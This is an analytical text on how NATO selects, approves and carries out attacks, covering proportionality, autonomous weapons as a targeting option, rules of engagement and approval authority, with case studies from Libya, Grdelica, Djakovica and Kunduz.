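A computer can already do much of the arithmetic in phase 3. It can draw the hazard area, count the buildings inside it, look up the population density and compare hundreds of combinations of bomb, fuze and direction. It would probably do this faster and more consistently than a tired analyst. It might also predict part of the military advantage, such as how many missile batteries would lose their radar picture without the command post.

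Besides predicting a strike's effects, someone has to judge how many civilian casualties would be too many for a given military advantage, and how much extra danger aircrews should accept to spare civilians. More data would improve the predictions, but it would not show how many civilian deaths would be justified to destroy a missile battery.

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013), Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of military law, defended a limited role for machines. He doubted that they could soon assess military advantage robustly, but thought that people could in principle programme conservative limits, such as a maximum level of civilian harm for destroying a tank, and adjust them as the battle changed. Human Rights Watch had taken the opposite view in *Losing Humanity* (2012), arguing that proportionality depends on context and that programmers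 cannot anticipate every situation in war.

Supporters of autonomous weapons can also point out that people disagree about how much civilian harm a given military advantage justifies. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the war crimes tribunal in The Hague thought that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would probably weigh military advantage against civilian injury differently. A machine would at least apply the same values every time.

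Consistency is an advantage, but the machine would be applying values that a person chose, perhaps weeks earlier and for a tank in open country rather than one parked beside a clinic. Schmitt's proposal therefore keeps the human value judgment but moves it to an earlier time, when the person making it knows less about the circumstances. Human Rights Watch's objection is stronger the more circumstances vary, so it applies more to a strike in a town than to one on an isolated warship at sea.

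### An autonomous weapon as one of the options

An autonomous weapon would enter NATO's process in phase 3, when staff could match it to a target like any other capability. It might suit the relief operation's mobile radars better than a bomb guided to fixed coordinates, because a radar could move before the bomb arrived. A weapon like the Harpy could circle nearby and wait for the radar to transmit. Staff would need to know much more than the size of its warhead to recommend such a weapon responsibly.

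Most importantly, they would need to know how often an autonomous weapon mistakes something else for its target. For an ordinary bomb, assuming that guidance works as designed mainly means assuming that the bomb hits the intended point. An autonomous weapon's guidance also includes recognising the target, so the same assumption would hide the risk of misidentification. Suppose a weapon wrongly identifies a civilian radar as military in 2 percent of encounters. If it encounters ten civilian radars and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong identification is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent. The 2 percent figure alone would therefore be of little use to a commander who did not know how many civilian radars were in the area.

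The effects radius is also harder to use with an autonomous weapon, because nobody knows in advance exactly where the weapon will strike. An American technique for moving targets might help. Analysts can draw the radius around civilian objects instead of the target, to mark the places where a strike would produce a high estimate of civilian harm. This would work for an autonomous weapon only if staff could keep it from attacking inside those places, for example by limiting its search area.

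Staff would also need to know what the weapon does if the radar stops transmitting, whether a crew can call it off, and what happens to the warhead if it finds no target. They would have to ask whether the tests included terrain, civilian signals and enemy decoys like those in the operation. If the state that owned the weapon would not share this information, NATO's staff could still estimate the blast, but they could not tell the commander how likely the weapon was to explode in the wrong place.

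### The board, the order and the record

In phase 3, working groups gather the nominations, match them to the available forces and send a draft of the joint prioritised target list to the Joint Targeting Coordination Board. The task force commander or a delegate normally chairs the board. Its members come from the task force headquarters and all the component commands, and national representatives join when necessary. Where possible, the country in which NATO is operating can also give or refuse its consent. The board checks the priorities and considers what intelligence NATO would lose by destroying a target, such as a command post whose messages it is intercepting. The board can approve the draft itself only if the commander has delegated that power.

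The commander makes the final decision in phase 4. When staff cannot remove the risk to civilians, they brief the commander on the options, and the commander approves or cancels that particular attack. Under the American doctrine of 2013, the commander could approve the list in whole or in part, add or remove targets, or approve a particular way of attacking one. A commander who approves plan C has decided on a target, a bomb, a fuze, an hour and an expected level of harm. Approving "air-defence radars in this area" would leave much more undecided.

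The approved list is an order for a set period, such as one air tasking cycle. Staff divide the targets among the component commands, so the air component may have to attack a target that the land component nominated. Junior commanders still have their own legal duties when they carry out the order. If one of them learns that dozens of civilians have taken shelter beside the command post, the commander's earlier approval does not excuse an attack that would now cause excessive harm.

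NATO considers formal records especially important in phases 2 and 4, and staff keep the target folders as operational records. Analysts using the American method must also put the assumptions behind their estimates in the folder. One purpose of these records is to let NATO respond to allegations of wrongdoing after an operation. For plan C, a good record would include the estimate, the age of the imagery, the plans staff rejected and the legal adviser's advice. It would also explain why the commander thought the expected harm was not excessive, which nobody could work out later from the estimate alone.

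### Libya in 2011

NATO's air campaign in Libya is a test of how far such care can protect civilians. From March to October 2011, NATO enforced a United Nations mandate to protect civilians, mainly by attacking government forces. Its aircraft flew nearly 18,000 armed sorties and used only precision-guided munitions. NATO told the UN's International Commission of Inquiry on Libya that it had applied a standard of "zero expectation" of death or injury to civilians. Under this standard, a strike was not supposed to go ahead if there was reason to believe it would harm any civilians.

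The commission's March 2012 report found that NATO had conducted a highly precise campaign with a demonstrable determination to avoid civilian casualties. The commission investigated 20 strikes and concluded that five had killed a total of 60 civilians and injured 55. Two others had damaged civilian infrastructure where the commission could not identify a military target. The deadliest incident was at Majer, where bombs killed 34 people on 8 August. According to the commission, 18 of them died in a later strike, after people had come to help the victims of the first.

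The commission examined only a small number of strikes and had reason to look for those that had gone wrong, so these figures do not give a casualty rate for the campaign. They also don't prove that NATO ignored its "zero expectation" standard, which describes what staff believed before an attack. NATO attributed one of the five strikes, in Tripoli in June, to a probable weapon failure, which the American method does not account for. People who rush to help after an explosion are also hard to include in an estimate, though anyone planning a second strike on the same place should expect them.

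NATO described the targets of the other four strikes as command posts or places where troops were gathering, but the commission said that neither the evidence at the sites nor the witnesses' accounts supported this. If the commission was right, staff made the main mistake before the estimate, when they decided what the buildings were. The 2015 edition of the American method incorporated lessons from the Libyan operation, but better estimates would not have corrected that mistake.

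Libya is a weaker test of how well commanders judge proportionality, because under a standard of zero expected civilian casualties they should rarely have had to decide whether some civilian deaths were worth a military gain. The commission found civilian casualties and no evidence of military use in some strikes. It could not reach a conclusion about those strikes from the information NATO had given it, and it recommended further investigation.

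## How people identify a target and carry out an attack

Once the task force commander has approved the joint prioritised target list, the component commands' staffs write orders in phase 5, and aircrews, gunners and drone operators find and attack the targets. In phase 6, other staff work out what the attacks achieved and whom they harmed. The crews are usually the last people to judge a target, and they may see something that no analyst or commander knew about, such as a truck that has moved or a train on a bridge.

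The air component's main order is the air tasking order, which gives aircraft their missions for a set period. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Air and Space Operations* (2026) describes a separate air tasking cycle in which planners choose weapons, allot aircraft, write this order and oversee the missions. Headquarters staff follow the attacks and can reassign aircraft if priorities change. Component commanders must make sure that somebody has validated and approved every target they pass down. NATO expects those who carry out an engagement to rely on the facts they have and those "that they should reasonably have obtained", so a crew that could easily have looked again before firing cannot excuse a mistake just by pointing to the target folder.

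### Positive identification

Before an attack, somebody has to be reasonably certain that the object the crew is looking at is a valid military objective. NATO calls this positive identification, which has two components, function and location. In the invented relief operation, the function might be "a truck-mounted radar that guides missiles onto aircraft", and the location would be the truck's measured position. Both have to belong to the same object, because a crew that finds the right kind of truck in the wrong valley may be looking at a different radar.

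People can reach this certainty by looking at the object, analysing its electronic emissions, or querying it with an identification system that friendly aircraft answer. To identify a person, they may use biometric data. Sensors supply much of the evidence, so it is easy to confuse positive identification with a sensor's classification of an object. A seeker that matches a radar signal to a stored library has classified the signal, but it has not established that the radar is a valid military objective. For example, a radar that friendly troops had just captured would still transmit the same signal.

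A match may be weaker evidence than it looks, even of the object's type. Suppose a seeker recognises 95 percent of military radars and wrongly reports a match for 5 percent of civilian ones. In an area with 2 military radars and 18 civilian ones, it would on average report 1.9 correct matches and 0.9 false ones, so about a third of its matches would be civilian. Over open sea with no civilian radars nearby, it would never mistake a civilian radar for a military one. The seeker's score doesn't take into account what else is in the area, but an analyst who has that information can allow for it.

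### Finding and engaging one radar

Suppose the relief operation's radar has passed validation, but its crew has driven it away from the village where analysts first recorded it. A component command can handle such a target in seven steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess. NATO also uses this sequence for dynamic targeting. (Its air doctrine names the same steps without "exploit".)

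In the **find** step, an analyst sees a signal from a farm track and has to decide whether to look into it, which may mean taking a drone off other work. Most signals go no further. To **fix** the radar, staff point other sensors at the farm track, including a camera to check what sent the signal. Specialists measure the coordinates, and others make a first assessment of the risk and estimate how long the radar will stay. If the camera shows an airport maintenance vehicle, they can drop the matter before anyone sends a weapon.

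Next, a drone operator has to **track** the radar continuously until the attack is over. This keeps the identification valid and shows how civilians and enemy soldiers behave around the truck. If the truck disappears into a shed and a similar one comes out ten minutes later, the operator can no longer be sure it's the same truck, and somebody has to identify it again.

In the **target** step, staff check the limits on collateral damage, the rules of engagement and the positions of friendly aircraft. They choose a weapon, and a person with the necessary authority gives final approval. That person can still refuse because of what the drone operator sees, such as a family approaching on foot. In the **engage** step, the crew and supporting staff keep watching. Depending on the type of weapon, they may be able to hold fire or steer it away until it passes the point of no return. After that, no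 one can influence its direct effects.

Staff can then **exploit** the attack, for example by listening as the enemy arranges a replacement radar. Finally they **assess** whether the radar is out of action and whether to attack again. This first assessment has to be quick for urgent targets, because the chance to make a second attack may not last.

Autonomous weapons can change the order of these steps. In NATO's sequence, a person approves the attack after other people have found, fixed and tracked the object. If a crew launches a weapon like the Harpy to search for radars, a person approves the attack first, and the weapon then finds and tracks a radar by itself. The person approving the launch may know a great deal about the area, but cannot take into account a family that arrives later.

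Component commands also use two other sequences. Land forces with their own area and some freedom to act may prefer "decide, detect, deliver, assess", in which staff settle most questions, including how accurate the identification must be, before looking for a target. Special operations forces commonly use "find, fix, finish, exploit, analyse, disseminate" against networks of people. In this sequence, they may wait until they have detected someone before asking for authority to attack.

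### Four routes to an attack

The number of people who have examined a target before the crew sees it depends on how the target reached the crew. **Deliberate targeting** deals with known, validated targets. Some are scheduled, such as a bridge that a crew will attack at a fixed hour. Others are on call: staff have planned the attack but must wait to find the target or for the right moment. The radar that left the village could be an on-call target. Staff would have prepared the attack slowly but would carry it out with the faster sequence described above.

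**Dynamic targeting**, usually carried out within the current 24 hours, covers targets that staff did not find or select in time for deliberate targeting. The target may be unexpected, or it may have been on the joint target list for weeks without anyone choosing to attack it. NATO requires staff to develop, validate and prioritise an unexpected target fully, even if they have minutes instead of days.

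A **time-sensitive target** usually warrants an immediate attack because it is critically important to the enemy, who will try hard to hide it. Staff may use deliberate or dynamic targeting, depending on the time available. The Council approves the categories of these targets in advance, and the task force commander approves a matrix that lists each category's priority, desired effect, authorised level of collateral damage and approving authority. In NATO's sample matrix, a surface-to-air missile system that threatens air operations has the highest priority, and forces are to attack it with whatever is available. Under the same matrix, forces may kill a military leader only if they cannot detain him.

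The matrix saves time, but a person still has to decide whether the object on the screen fits one of its rows. The commander sets a minimum standard of identification, which may require several sensors or sources. For a particularly dangerous target, the commander may accept more risk than usual and allow an attack as soon as forces detect it, but only within the law.

**Combat engagement** is for situations too immediate even for dynamic targeting, such as a tank crew meeting enemy tanks at a crossroads. The crew acts under the law and the Council's rules of engagement, without a board or target folder. Self-defence is outside all four routes. Belgium recorded a reservation about a diagram in NATO's doctrine that seemed to place some self-defence outside the law of armed conflict, insisting that this law still applied.

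NATO does not set out the checks route by route, so the comparison below follows from its definitions and its guidance on time-sensitive targets.

| Earlier human check | Deliberate | Dynamic | Time-sensitive | Combat engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council approves the target set | Kept | Kept | Kept, with categories approved in advance | Not specified; the Council's rules of engagement apply |
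| Analysts develop the target and check the intelligence | Kept | Kept if already done, otherwise shortened | Same as dynamic, unless staff prepared the target earlier | Dropped |
| Staff validate the particular target | Kept | Kept if already done, otherwise shortened | Same, with criteria set in advance | Dropped |
| Staff estimate collateral damage | Kept | Usually shortened | Usually shortened, with a limit set in advance | Dropped as a formal step; the duty to judge proportionality remains |
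| Commander puts the target on the prioritised list | Kept | Usually dropped | Usually replaced by the matrix | Dropped |
| Someone identifies the target before the attack | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept, sometimes within seconds |

People often propose autonomous weapons for the fast routes, because a machine can react sooner than a crew and can keep working if the enemy jams its radio link. Going by the table, it matters which fast route they mean. If an officer sends a searching weapon after an on-call radar that staff have already developed and validated as a target, the weapon takes over only the last few steps, and nearly all the earlier checks remain. If a unit uses the same weapon for combat engagement, nobody examines the particular target, either beforehand or at the moment of attack. The only judgments left are the general ones in the rules of engagement and those of the people who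 built, tested and launched the weapon.

A faster weapon does not speed up the slow parts of dynamic targeting. If staff need forty minutes to establish that a building is not a school, a weapon that can attack within two seconds of detecting its target saves them very little time, unless they are tempted to skip that check.

### The duty to stop

Facts can change after someone approves an attack, and Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires an unlawful attack to be cancelled or suspended whichever of these routes was used to approve it. NATO repeats the rule with "should" instead of the treaty's "shall", but states that have ratified the treaty are still bound by it.

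The duty doesn't require anyone to do the impossible, such as call back an artillery shell or act on a fact that hasn't reached them. What it requires in practice therefore depends a good deal on decisions made before the attack, such as whether another aircraft watches the road and whether the crew uses a weapon it can still divert.

### The Grdelica bridge in 1999

On 12 April 1999, a NATO aircraft attacked a railway bridge over the Grdelica gorge in southern Serbia. NATO regarded the bridge as part of a supply route for Serb forces in Kosovo. A person in the aircraft guided the bomb, watching the bridge on a small screen from many miles away. Shortly before noon, a passenger train with five carriages came onto the bridge, and the bomb hit it. The aircraft circled back and dropped a second bomb at the other end of the bridge, and that bomb also hit the train. At least ten people died.

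General Wesley Clark, then NATO's Supreme Allied Commander, told reporters the next day that the pilot had seen the train with less than a second to go and could no longer divert the bomb. He showed the cockpit video to support this. Ekkehard Wenz, a German who wrote a technical report on the footage, later argued that the person guiding the bomb had considerably more time. Amnesty International's *NATO/Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, "Collateral Damage" or Unlawful Killings?* (2000) cites a newspaper report that the video had run at three times its real speed. NATO's spokesman told Amnesty that analysts sped up the tapes because they had so many to review.

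The committee that reviewed NATO's bombing for the prosecutor of the ICTY, the war crimes tribunal in The Hague, examined both accounts and concluded that even by Wenz's estimate the crew had probably had less than seven or eight seconds. It also rejected his view that the weapons officer had aimed at the train, because the cross hairs stayed on the bridge while the train came into view. At 80 kilometres an hour, a train covers about 180 metres in eight seconds, more than three times the estimated length of the bridge. Somebody looking for trains might have noticed it in that time, but the person guiding the bomb was concentrating on an aim point, as Clark emphasised.

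A person guided the first bomb almost to impact, but this did not save the passengers. An earlier precaution might have saved them. Amnesty International argued that the attacking aircraft, or another one, could have flown over the area first and waited for the train to cross. The committee nevertheless did not find enough in the first attack to justify an investigation.

The second bomb is harder to excuse, because the crew knew by then that they had hit a train and had the time it took to circle back, not just a few seconds, to decide. Clark said that the pilot believed he still had to accomplish his mission, and that smoke and cloud hid the bridge until the last moment, when he saw that the train had slid forward. Amnesty International answered that the crew knew the train was on the bridge, even if smoke hid its exact position. It concluded that going ahead appeared to have violated Article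 57 unless destroying the bridge at that moment was important enough to justify the likely deaths, an argument NATO had not made.

The ICTY committee disagreed about whether the crew had been reckless, but agreed that the prosecutor should not investigate. That decision concerned criminal responsibility, so it does not refute Amnesty's argument about precautions. Amnesty seems to have the better case on the second bomb. Smoke over a damaged passenger train is a reason to wait, and the public accounts don't explain why the bridge had to be destroyed immediately. The crew had an opportunity to reconsider, but apparently didn't take it because of how they understood the mission.

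Two days later NATO crews did suspend an attack, but very late. Near Djakovica in Kosovo, aircraft at about 15,000 feet bombed what their pilots believed were military convoys. The vehicles included tractors carrying refugees, and 70 to 75 people died. NATO said the vehicles looked like tractors on the cockpit video but like military vehicles to the naked eye. The first bomb fell at about 11:10. At around 12:40 somebody questioned whether Serb forces would travel in so large a convoy, and an order to stop until the target could be verified came at about 13:00. The ICTY committee credited the crews with stopping once they suspected civilians were present, and recommended no investigation. It also thought they could have benefited from viewing the convoy from lower down early on, though flying lower would have exposed them to air defences.

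### The Kunduz hospital in 2015

At Grdelica, the crew correctly identified the bridge but did not see the train in time. On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130U gunship attacked a hospital in the Afghan city of Kunduz because its crew had identified the wrong building. Doctors Without Borders (2016), the medical charity that ran the hospital, reported 42 dead, including 14 of its staff.

This was an American attack, made outside NATO's targeting cycle. NATO had a training mission in Afghanistan at the time, and the same American general, John Campbell, led both that mission and the separate US force, US Forces-Afghanistan. But the people who requested and carried out the strike belonged to the US force and acted under American command and rules of engagement. They were supporting Afghan troops who were trying to retake the city from the Taliban. The case is therefore a test of how well people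 identify targets in general, but we can learn little from it about NATO's boards and lists.

Campbell appointed Major General William Hickman to investigate. Hickman reported on 11 November 2015, according to U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016). CENTCOM, the American command responsible for the region, said his team interviewed more than 65 witnesses. Campbell gave reporters the main findings that month.

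The intended target was an Afghan intelligence compound that the Taliban had seized. The Daily Herald's *Afghan hospital said to be misidentified before being bombed* (2015) reported that Afghan special forces had told the American commander on the ground that they planned to raid it that night. The gunship had taken off 69 minutes early to help troops in an emergency, without a normal briefing or the no-strike list. Equipment failed during the flight, and the crew could no longer send video or exchange electronic messages. The crew then came to believe that someone had fired a missile at them and moved several miles farther away, which made their targeting systems less accurate.

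An American controller on the ground passed the crew the coordinates of the intelligence compound. When the crew entered the coordinates, the aircraft's sensors pointed at an open field. The crew looked for a nearby building that matched the description they had been given and settled on the hospital. After the aircraft returned to its normal orbit, the same coordinates pointed to the correct compound, but the crew stayed with the hospital, relying on the description of the target's function over the coordinates.

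The hospital was about 400 metres from the intended target. Neither the ground commander nor the controller could see it. According to *Aircrew Had Doubts in Kunduz Airstrike; Ground Team Said 'Engage'* (2016), the crew repeatedly asked the ground team to confirm the target before their commander gave in. The crew did not know that the building they could see was a hospital. The ground team was confirming an attack on the compound it had in mind and could not see that the crew was looking at something else.

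According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Leadership Failures at Many Levels*, the crew watched the hospital for 68 minutes before firing 211 rounds over about half an hour, so they were not short of time. Campbell said they had seen no hostile activity there. One minute before firing, they sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters at Bagram air base, which had the no-strike list. Doctors Without Borders had given American commanders those coordinates well before the attack, as *'Fog of War' Led to Deadly Kunduz Hospital Strike* (2016) noted. Nobody at the headquarters realised they matched an entry on the list. A computer that compared the two would probably have raised an alarm at once, so this particular mistake supports giving people more automatic help.

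The attack could also have ended sooner. By Campbell's account, the gunship opened fire at 2:08 a.m., and a member of Doctors Without Borders reached an American officer at Bagram by telephone at 2:20. The headquarters and the ground commander did not understand what was happening until 2:37, and by then the crew had stopped firing. In a statement from the charity, the president of its Belgian section called it "incomprehensible" that nobody had called off the attack. The people at headquarters needed to recognize that the caller's hospital was the crew's target, and they had lost the video that might have helped.

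CENTCOM (2016) attributed the attack to human errors, compounded by process and equipment failures, and found that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. It disciplined 16 people (Garamone, 2016) but did not consider the attack a war crime. The investigators reserved that label for intentional acts (Red River Radio, 2016) and concluded that nobody involved had known the building was a hospital. The charity disputed that a war crime requires intent and asked for an independent inquiry.

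The Afghan forces had planned raids on two places but described only one, so some doubt also remained about whether the second was the hospital. *Answers to MSF's Questions in Response to the U.S. Military Investigation* (2020), an insider's reply to the charity, considers this unlikely because the ground commander remembered the second place as farther north, and the hospital lay to the south. That fits the official account, but it rests on one officer's memory of a conversation.

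### Learning what an attack did

In phase 6, staff assess damage on three levels. For the invented radar, they check whether the bomb wrecked the antenna (physical damage), whether the radar can still track aircraft (its function), and whether the enemy can still threaten the air corridor (the whole air-defence system). The enemy may still threaten the corridor after losing the radar, since a second one could take over within the hour. Intelligence staff lead this work. Operations staff assess how well the weapons performed and may recommend a different bomb, fuze or tactic, while trained analysts record the actual collateral damage.

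NATO also requires a way of tracking civilian casualties and suggests recording their sex and age, so that planners can reduce the harm in later operations. This is difficult from the air. A camera may show a collapsed roof but not who was under it, and cockpit video usually ends at impact. Staff may have to depend on local authorities, hospitals, journalists or the victims themselves. In Libya, NATO had no ground troops to inspect the places it had bombed. If staff do not look for civilian casualties, they can record a strike that killed civilians as a success.

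Staff may use the assessment to advise the commander to attack again in the next cycle, take a target off the list or deal with the consequences of a mistake. A quick decision to attack again can be dangerous. At Grdelica, the crew dropped a second bomb after assessing whether the bridge was still standing. NATO's present doctrine requires staff to reassess collateral damage when they consider another attack, which at Grdelica would have meant considering the train.

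People can also use what they learn from one attack to change the rules for later ones. After Djakovica, the air commander, General Michael Short, ordered crews not to attack military vehicles mixed with civilian ones. Human Rights Watch, in comments that the ICTY committee quoted, took this as an admission that the earlier precautions had been insufficient. After Kunduz, American commanders ordered crews to load important information before take-off so that they would rely less on data links in flight.

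The Kunduz investigators could reconstruct the error because they could ask the crew why it had followed the description instead of the coordinates. If an autonomous weapon attacked the wrong building, investigators could question the people who launched it, but they might not know why the weapon selected that building. Investigators would need a record of what its sensors detected and how it classified the building, and the explosion might destroy that record unless the weapon had already transmitted it.

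## Rules of engagement and the authority to use force

A pilot who has correctly identified an enemy radar still needs permission to attack it. NATO's rules of engagement must allow force against that kind of target, in that place and at that time. A commander with target engagement authority must also approve the attack. Political leaders set the limits of both permissions, and commanders at each level below can narrow them. With an autonomous weapon, people have to apply most of these limits before the weapon finds a target.

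### How the rules differ from other limits

NATO's rules of engagement cover provocative actions as well as force. A fighter pilot who locks a fire-control radar onto another aircraft has not hurt anyone, but the other pilot may well expect a missile, so the North Atlantic Council may want to decide in advance who can do this and when. The rules are one of several limits on an attack.

| Limit | What it settles | Who sets it |
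|---|---|---|
| Law of armed conflict | What nobody may do in any armed conflict | States, through treaties and custom |
| Rules of engagement | When, where, how and against whom forces may use force in this operation | The Council |
| Targeting guidance | Which targets matter, and in what order | The Supreme Commander and the task force commander |
| Target engagement authority | Which commander may approve a particular attack | The Council and the commanders below it |
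| National caveat | What one country's forces will not do | That country |

Rules of engagement can forbid what the law permits. In the invented relief operation, the Council might prohibit attacks on bridges because aid convoys will need them next month, even if enemy ammunition trucks are using them now. A pilot who bombed a bridge anyway would disobey an order but not necessarily break the law of armed conflict. But NATO does not allow its guidance to be looser than the law, so no rule could authorise an attack on civilians. Some rules only repeat the law for emphasis. The *Operational Law Handbook 2020* (2020), an American manual for military lawyers, gives the ban on destroying religious or cultural property as an example.

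Targeting guidance sets priorities. The rules of engagement might permit attacks on any enemy tank, while the guidance puts tanks near the bottom of the list because the enemy's radars are the main danger to relief flights.

Self-defence does not require the Council's permission. NATO's members generally accept that it includes necessary and proportionate force, even deadly force, against an actual or imminent attack, though each country applies its own law. "Proportionate" here means limited to the force needed to stop the threat, whereas proportionality in the law on attacks involves weighing civilian deaths against military advantage.

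Armed forces have traditionally relied on rules of engagement most in situations short of armed conflict, according to the Lieber Institute's *Rules of Engagement in Large-Scale Combat Operations* (2024). More recently, they have also used these rules to govern force in wars, including NATO's operations in Afghanistan and Libya.

### From a request to an order

NATO's policy on rules of engagement is a Military Committee document called MC 362. It was still "under development" in October 1997, according to a NATO concept for peace support operations (NATO, 1997). A revised version, MC 362/1, followed on 30 June 2003, according to *The Development of NATO's Rules of Engagement* (Lin, 2014). The current version, MC 362/2, dates from 2019, and NATO's *AJP-3*, the alliance's doctrine for conducting operations, lists it among its references.

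The policy includes a catalogue of numbered model rules. Planners choose the ones they need and fill in details such as the area or the forces concerned. Suppose the rules for the relief operation allow an attack on a radar only after it has guided a missile. The air component commander thinks this is too late and wants permission to attack certain mobile radars as soon as crews identify them.

The air component commander asks the task force commander for a new rule, and the task force commander sends a formal request to the Supreme Allied Commander Europe. The request then goes through the Military Committee to the Council. The Council decides by consensus, so a single member can block the rule or insist on a smaller area. If the Council authorises the rule, the Supreme Commander issues an implementing order to the task force, and the task force commander issues one to the component commands.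 Each commander can pass on less permission than he received, but not more. The air component commander might therefore receive the rule with an added condition, for example that crews must first confirm the radar's type with two sensors.

Rules of engagement can take a long time to put in place, so staff normally draft them while planning the operation. The Supreme Commander's headquarters tells the task force how to ask for a rule to be extended or clarified. A crew unsure whether a rule covers a particular radar can ask its own headquarters, but the crew can't extend the rule.

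NATO publishes doctrine that refers to MC 362 but normally keeps an operation's actual rules secret so that enemies cannot exploit them. For example, if an enemy knew that crews could not fire on a radar until it had guided a missile, the enemy could safely leave the radar on until then. But secrecy also means that outsiders can rarely check whether an attack complied with the rules. For general study, they can use the public *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement*, which Cole, Drew and colleagues prepared as a common reference for any country's training or operations.

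### Hostile act and hostile intent

Many rules of engagement depend on the other side's conduct rather than its status. A **hostile act** is an attack, or another deliberate act that seriously endangers the force. **Hostile intent** is a threat that has not yet become an act. According to public accounts of NATO's policy, before concluding that the other side has hostile intent, a person needs evidence that it is able and prepared to do harm, and some indication, possibly from intelligence, that it means to do so.

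In the relief operation, a missile battery beside the air corridor is able to shoot down an aircraft. If its launchers are pointing at the sky and its crew is at work, it is also prepared to do so. But the crew may be training or guarding its own airspace, as it did every week before the crisis. An intercepted order to fire on the next aircraft would be good evidence of intent. A fire-control radar following a relief aircraft would be weaker evidence, though a pilot with only seconds to react might reasonably act on it.

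Countries differ on how hostile intent relates to self-defence. The American standing rules, in force since June 2005, define hostile intent as the threat of imminent force and treat a response to it as self-defence. NATO's policy also provides rules for hostile intent that falls short of an imminent attack. Many members would not consider a response to that self-defence, so the force would need the Council's permission. An American and a European officer could agree about what a missile battery's crew was doing but disagree about whether they needed a rule authorising them to attack it.

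### Who may approve an attack

The targeting annex names the commanders who hold target engagement authority. They may delegate it further if their own orders permit. When they do, they must consider the target set, the level of risk, the weapon and the expected collateral damage.

The Council authorises a level of collateral damage for each operation. The Supreme Commander passes this authority on to the task force, but may keep some of it. The task force commander can then approve attacks within the level he has received, and may delegate lower levels to the component commands. In the relief operation, where the task force commander may approve up to three estimated civilian casualties, the full scale might look like this, with invented figures.

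| Estimated civilian casualties in one attack | Who may approve it |
|---|---|
| None | Air component commander |
| 1 to 3 | Joint task force commander |
| 4 to 10 | Supreme Allied Commander Europe |
| More than 10 | North Atlantic Council |

A scale like this ensures that more senior people examine more dangerous attacks. If the limits apply to each attack separately, however, the task force commander could approve ten attacks with an estimate of three casualties each, 30 in total, without asking anyone, but would have to refer a single attack with an estimate of four. Someone therefore has to track the total.

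In close air support, where aircraft attack enemies near friendly troops, the authority to use force can be held much lower in the chain of command. The commander the aircraft are supporting may delegate it for specific engagements to a controller, who then clears the aircrew to release weapons. NATO still holds that commander responsible for any bomb dropped. Cyber operations may need approval from a higher level than usual, and NATO may have no authority over a member's own offensive cyber operations.

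### A target above the task force commander's authority

The task force commander could not approve plan B, which was to drop a heavy bomb on the enemy command post at night, because staff estimated six civilian casualties in the apartment block next to it. Suppose he still wants to use plan B because relief flights start at dawn and he cannot wait until midday, when fewer people are at home.

His staff send the nomination to the Supreme Commander's headquarters, which convenes a **Strategic Targeting Board** whenever a target exceeds the task force's authority, or when the task force wants to attack a restricted target, take something off the no-strike list or attack something outside the approved target sets. The board can let the nomination go forward or return it for more work. A careful board would probably return plan B and ask about bomb size, because two of the smaller bombs from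 plan D would be almost as likely to wreck the control room without putting the apartment block inside the effects radius.

If the task force has a good answer, for instance that its aircraft cannot safely make a second pass, the nomination goes to the **Target Clearance Board**, which presents it to the Supreme Commander for a decision. By the scale above, six casualties are within his own authority, but he must refer the attack to the Council if it has reserved that kind of target for itself.

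The Council's initiating directive may tell the Supreme Commander to identify **sensitive targets**, which need a strategic or national decision whatever the casualty estimate. A telephone exchange that serves a neutral country's embassy might be one, even if it is empty at night. Staff usually identify sensitive targets in phase 1 or 2 of the targeting cycle. Once validated, they go on the restricted list and through NATO's sensitive target approval and review process. Only the authority that imposed a restriction can lift it, so the Supreme Commander could not lift a restriction the Council had placed on the telephone exchange.

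The review gives more people a chance to find a mistake, but they all depend on the same target folder unless somebody collects new evidence. The review also takes time. If the Supreme Commander approves plan B at midnight for a 4 a.m. attack, the number of people in the apartment block may change before it begins.

### What each country keeps for itself

A target that has passed all of NATO's checks may still need a national government's consent, because NATO's members supply the aircraft, ships and troops and keep the right to decide how to use them. Members tell NATO about their restrictions, called national caveats, as early as possible, preferably before a crisis. One country might forbid its pilots to attack anything within a kilometre of a school. Another might accept no expected civilian casualties, even though the Council has allowed some for the operation.

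Each contributing country may place a **national approval authority** at the Supreme Commander's headquarters or the task force. National legal, policy and targeting advisers support this official, who can approve targets on the country's behalf or veto its participation in an attack. The official refers any target that exceeds his or her delegated limit to the government at home. Officers used to call this official a "red card holder". NATO removed the term from its doctrine in 2021 but kept the function.

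A country's veto stops only its own forces. If a Danish official refused plan B, the task force commander could ask whether another country's aircraft were available, though the refusal might make him reconsider the plan. National governments may also review targets they consider sensitive, even if NATO does not. They are supposed to warn NATO in advance so staff can allow time for these reviews.

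Partner countries outside NATO have similar powers over their own territory. If NATO operates there, it may need the partner's list of protected places, a contact who can quickly approve attacks, and a maximum casualty estimate for each engagement.

For autonomous weapons, caveats could be both a safeguard and a source of confusion. A government could refuse to let its forces launch such a weapon, or allow it only at sea. A ban on attacks within a kilometre of a school is easy to turn into map coordinates if the map shows every school. But an official would have to decide before each launch whether a caveat against "offensive operations" applied. If one country owned the weapon and another country's officer wanted to use it, both countries' limits might apply.

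### Standing permission in air defence

Air-defence crews may have less than a minute to react to a missile, which is far too little time for a targeting board to review the target. Commanders therefore give them a **weapons control status**, a standing order that applies to whole groups of aircraft or missiles until somebody changes it.

- **Weapons hold:** crews may fire only in self-defence or on a formal order.
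- **Weapons tight:** crews may also fire at targets they have positively identified as hostile.
- **Weapons free:** crews may fire at any target they have not positively identified as friendly.

Suppose ten aircraft approach a ship. Its crew identifies four as hostile and three as friendly, and cannot identify the other three. No aircraft has attacked, and nobody has given an order to fire.

| Status | Aircraft the crew may fire at | What happens to the unidentified three |
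|---|---|---|
| Hold | 0 | Crew may not fire |
| Tight | 4 | Crew may not fire |
| Free | 7 | Crew may fire |

Moving from "tight" to "free" mainly changes who bears the risk when the crew cannot identify an aircraft. Under "tight", an unidentified enemy may get through, while under "free", the crew may shoot down an airliner with a faulty transponder. The law protects the airliner under either status, so a responsible commander would declare "free" only where there was good reason to think that no civilian aircraft were flying, such as inside a closed area during a missile attack.

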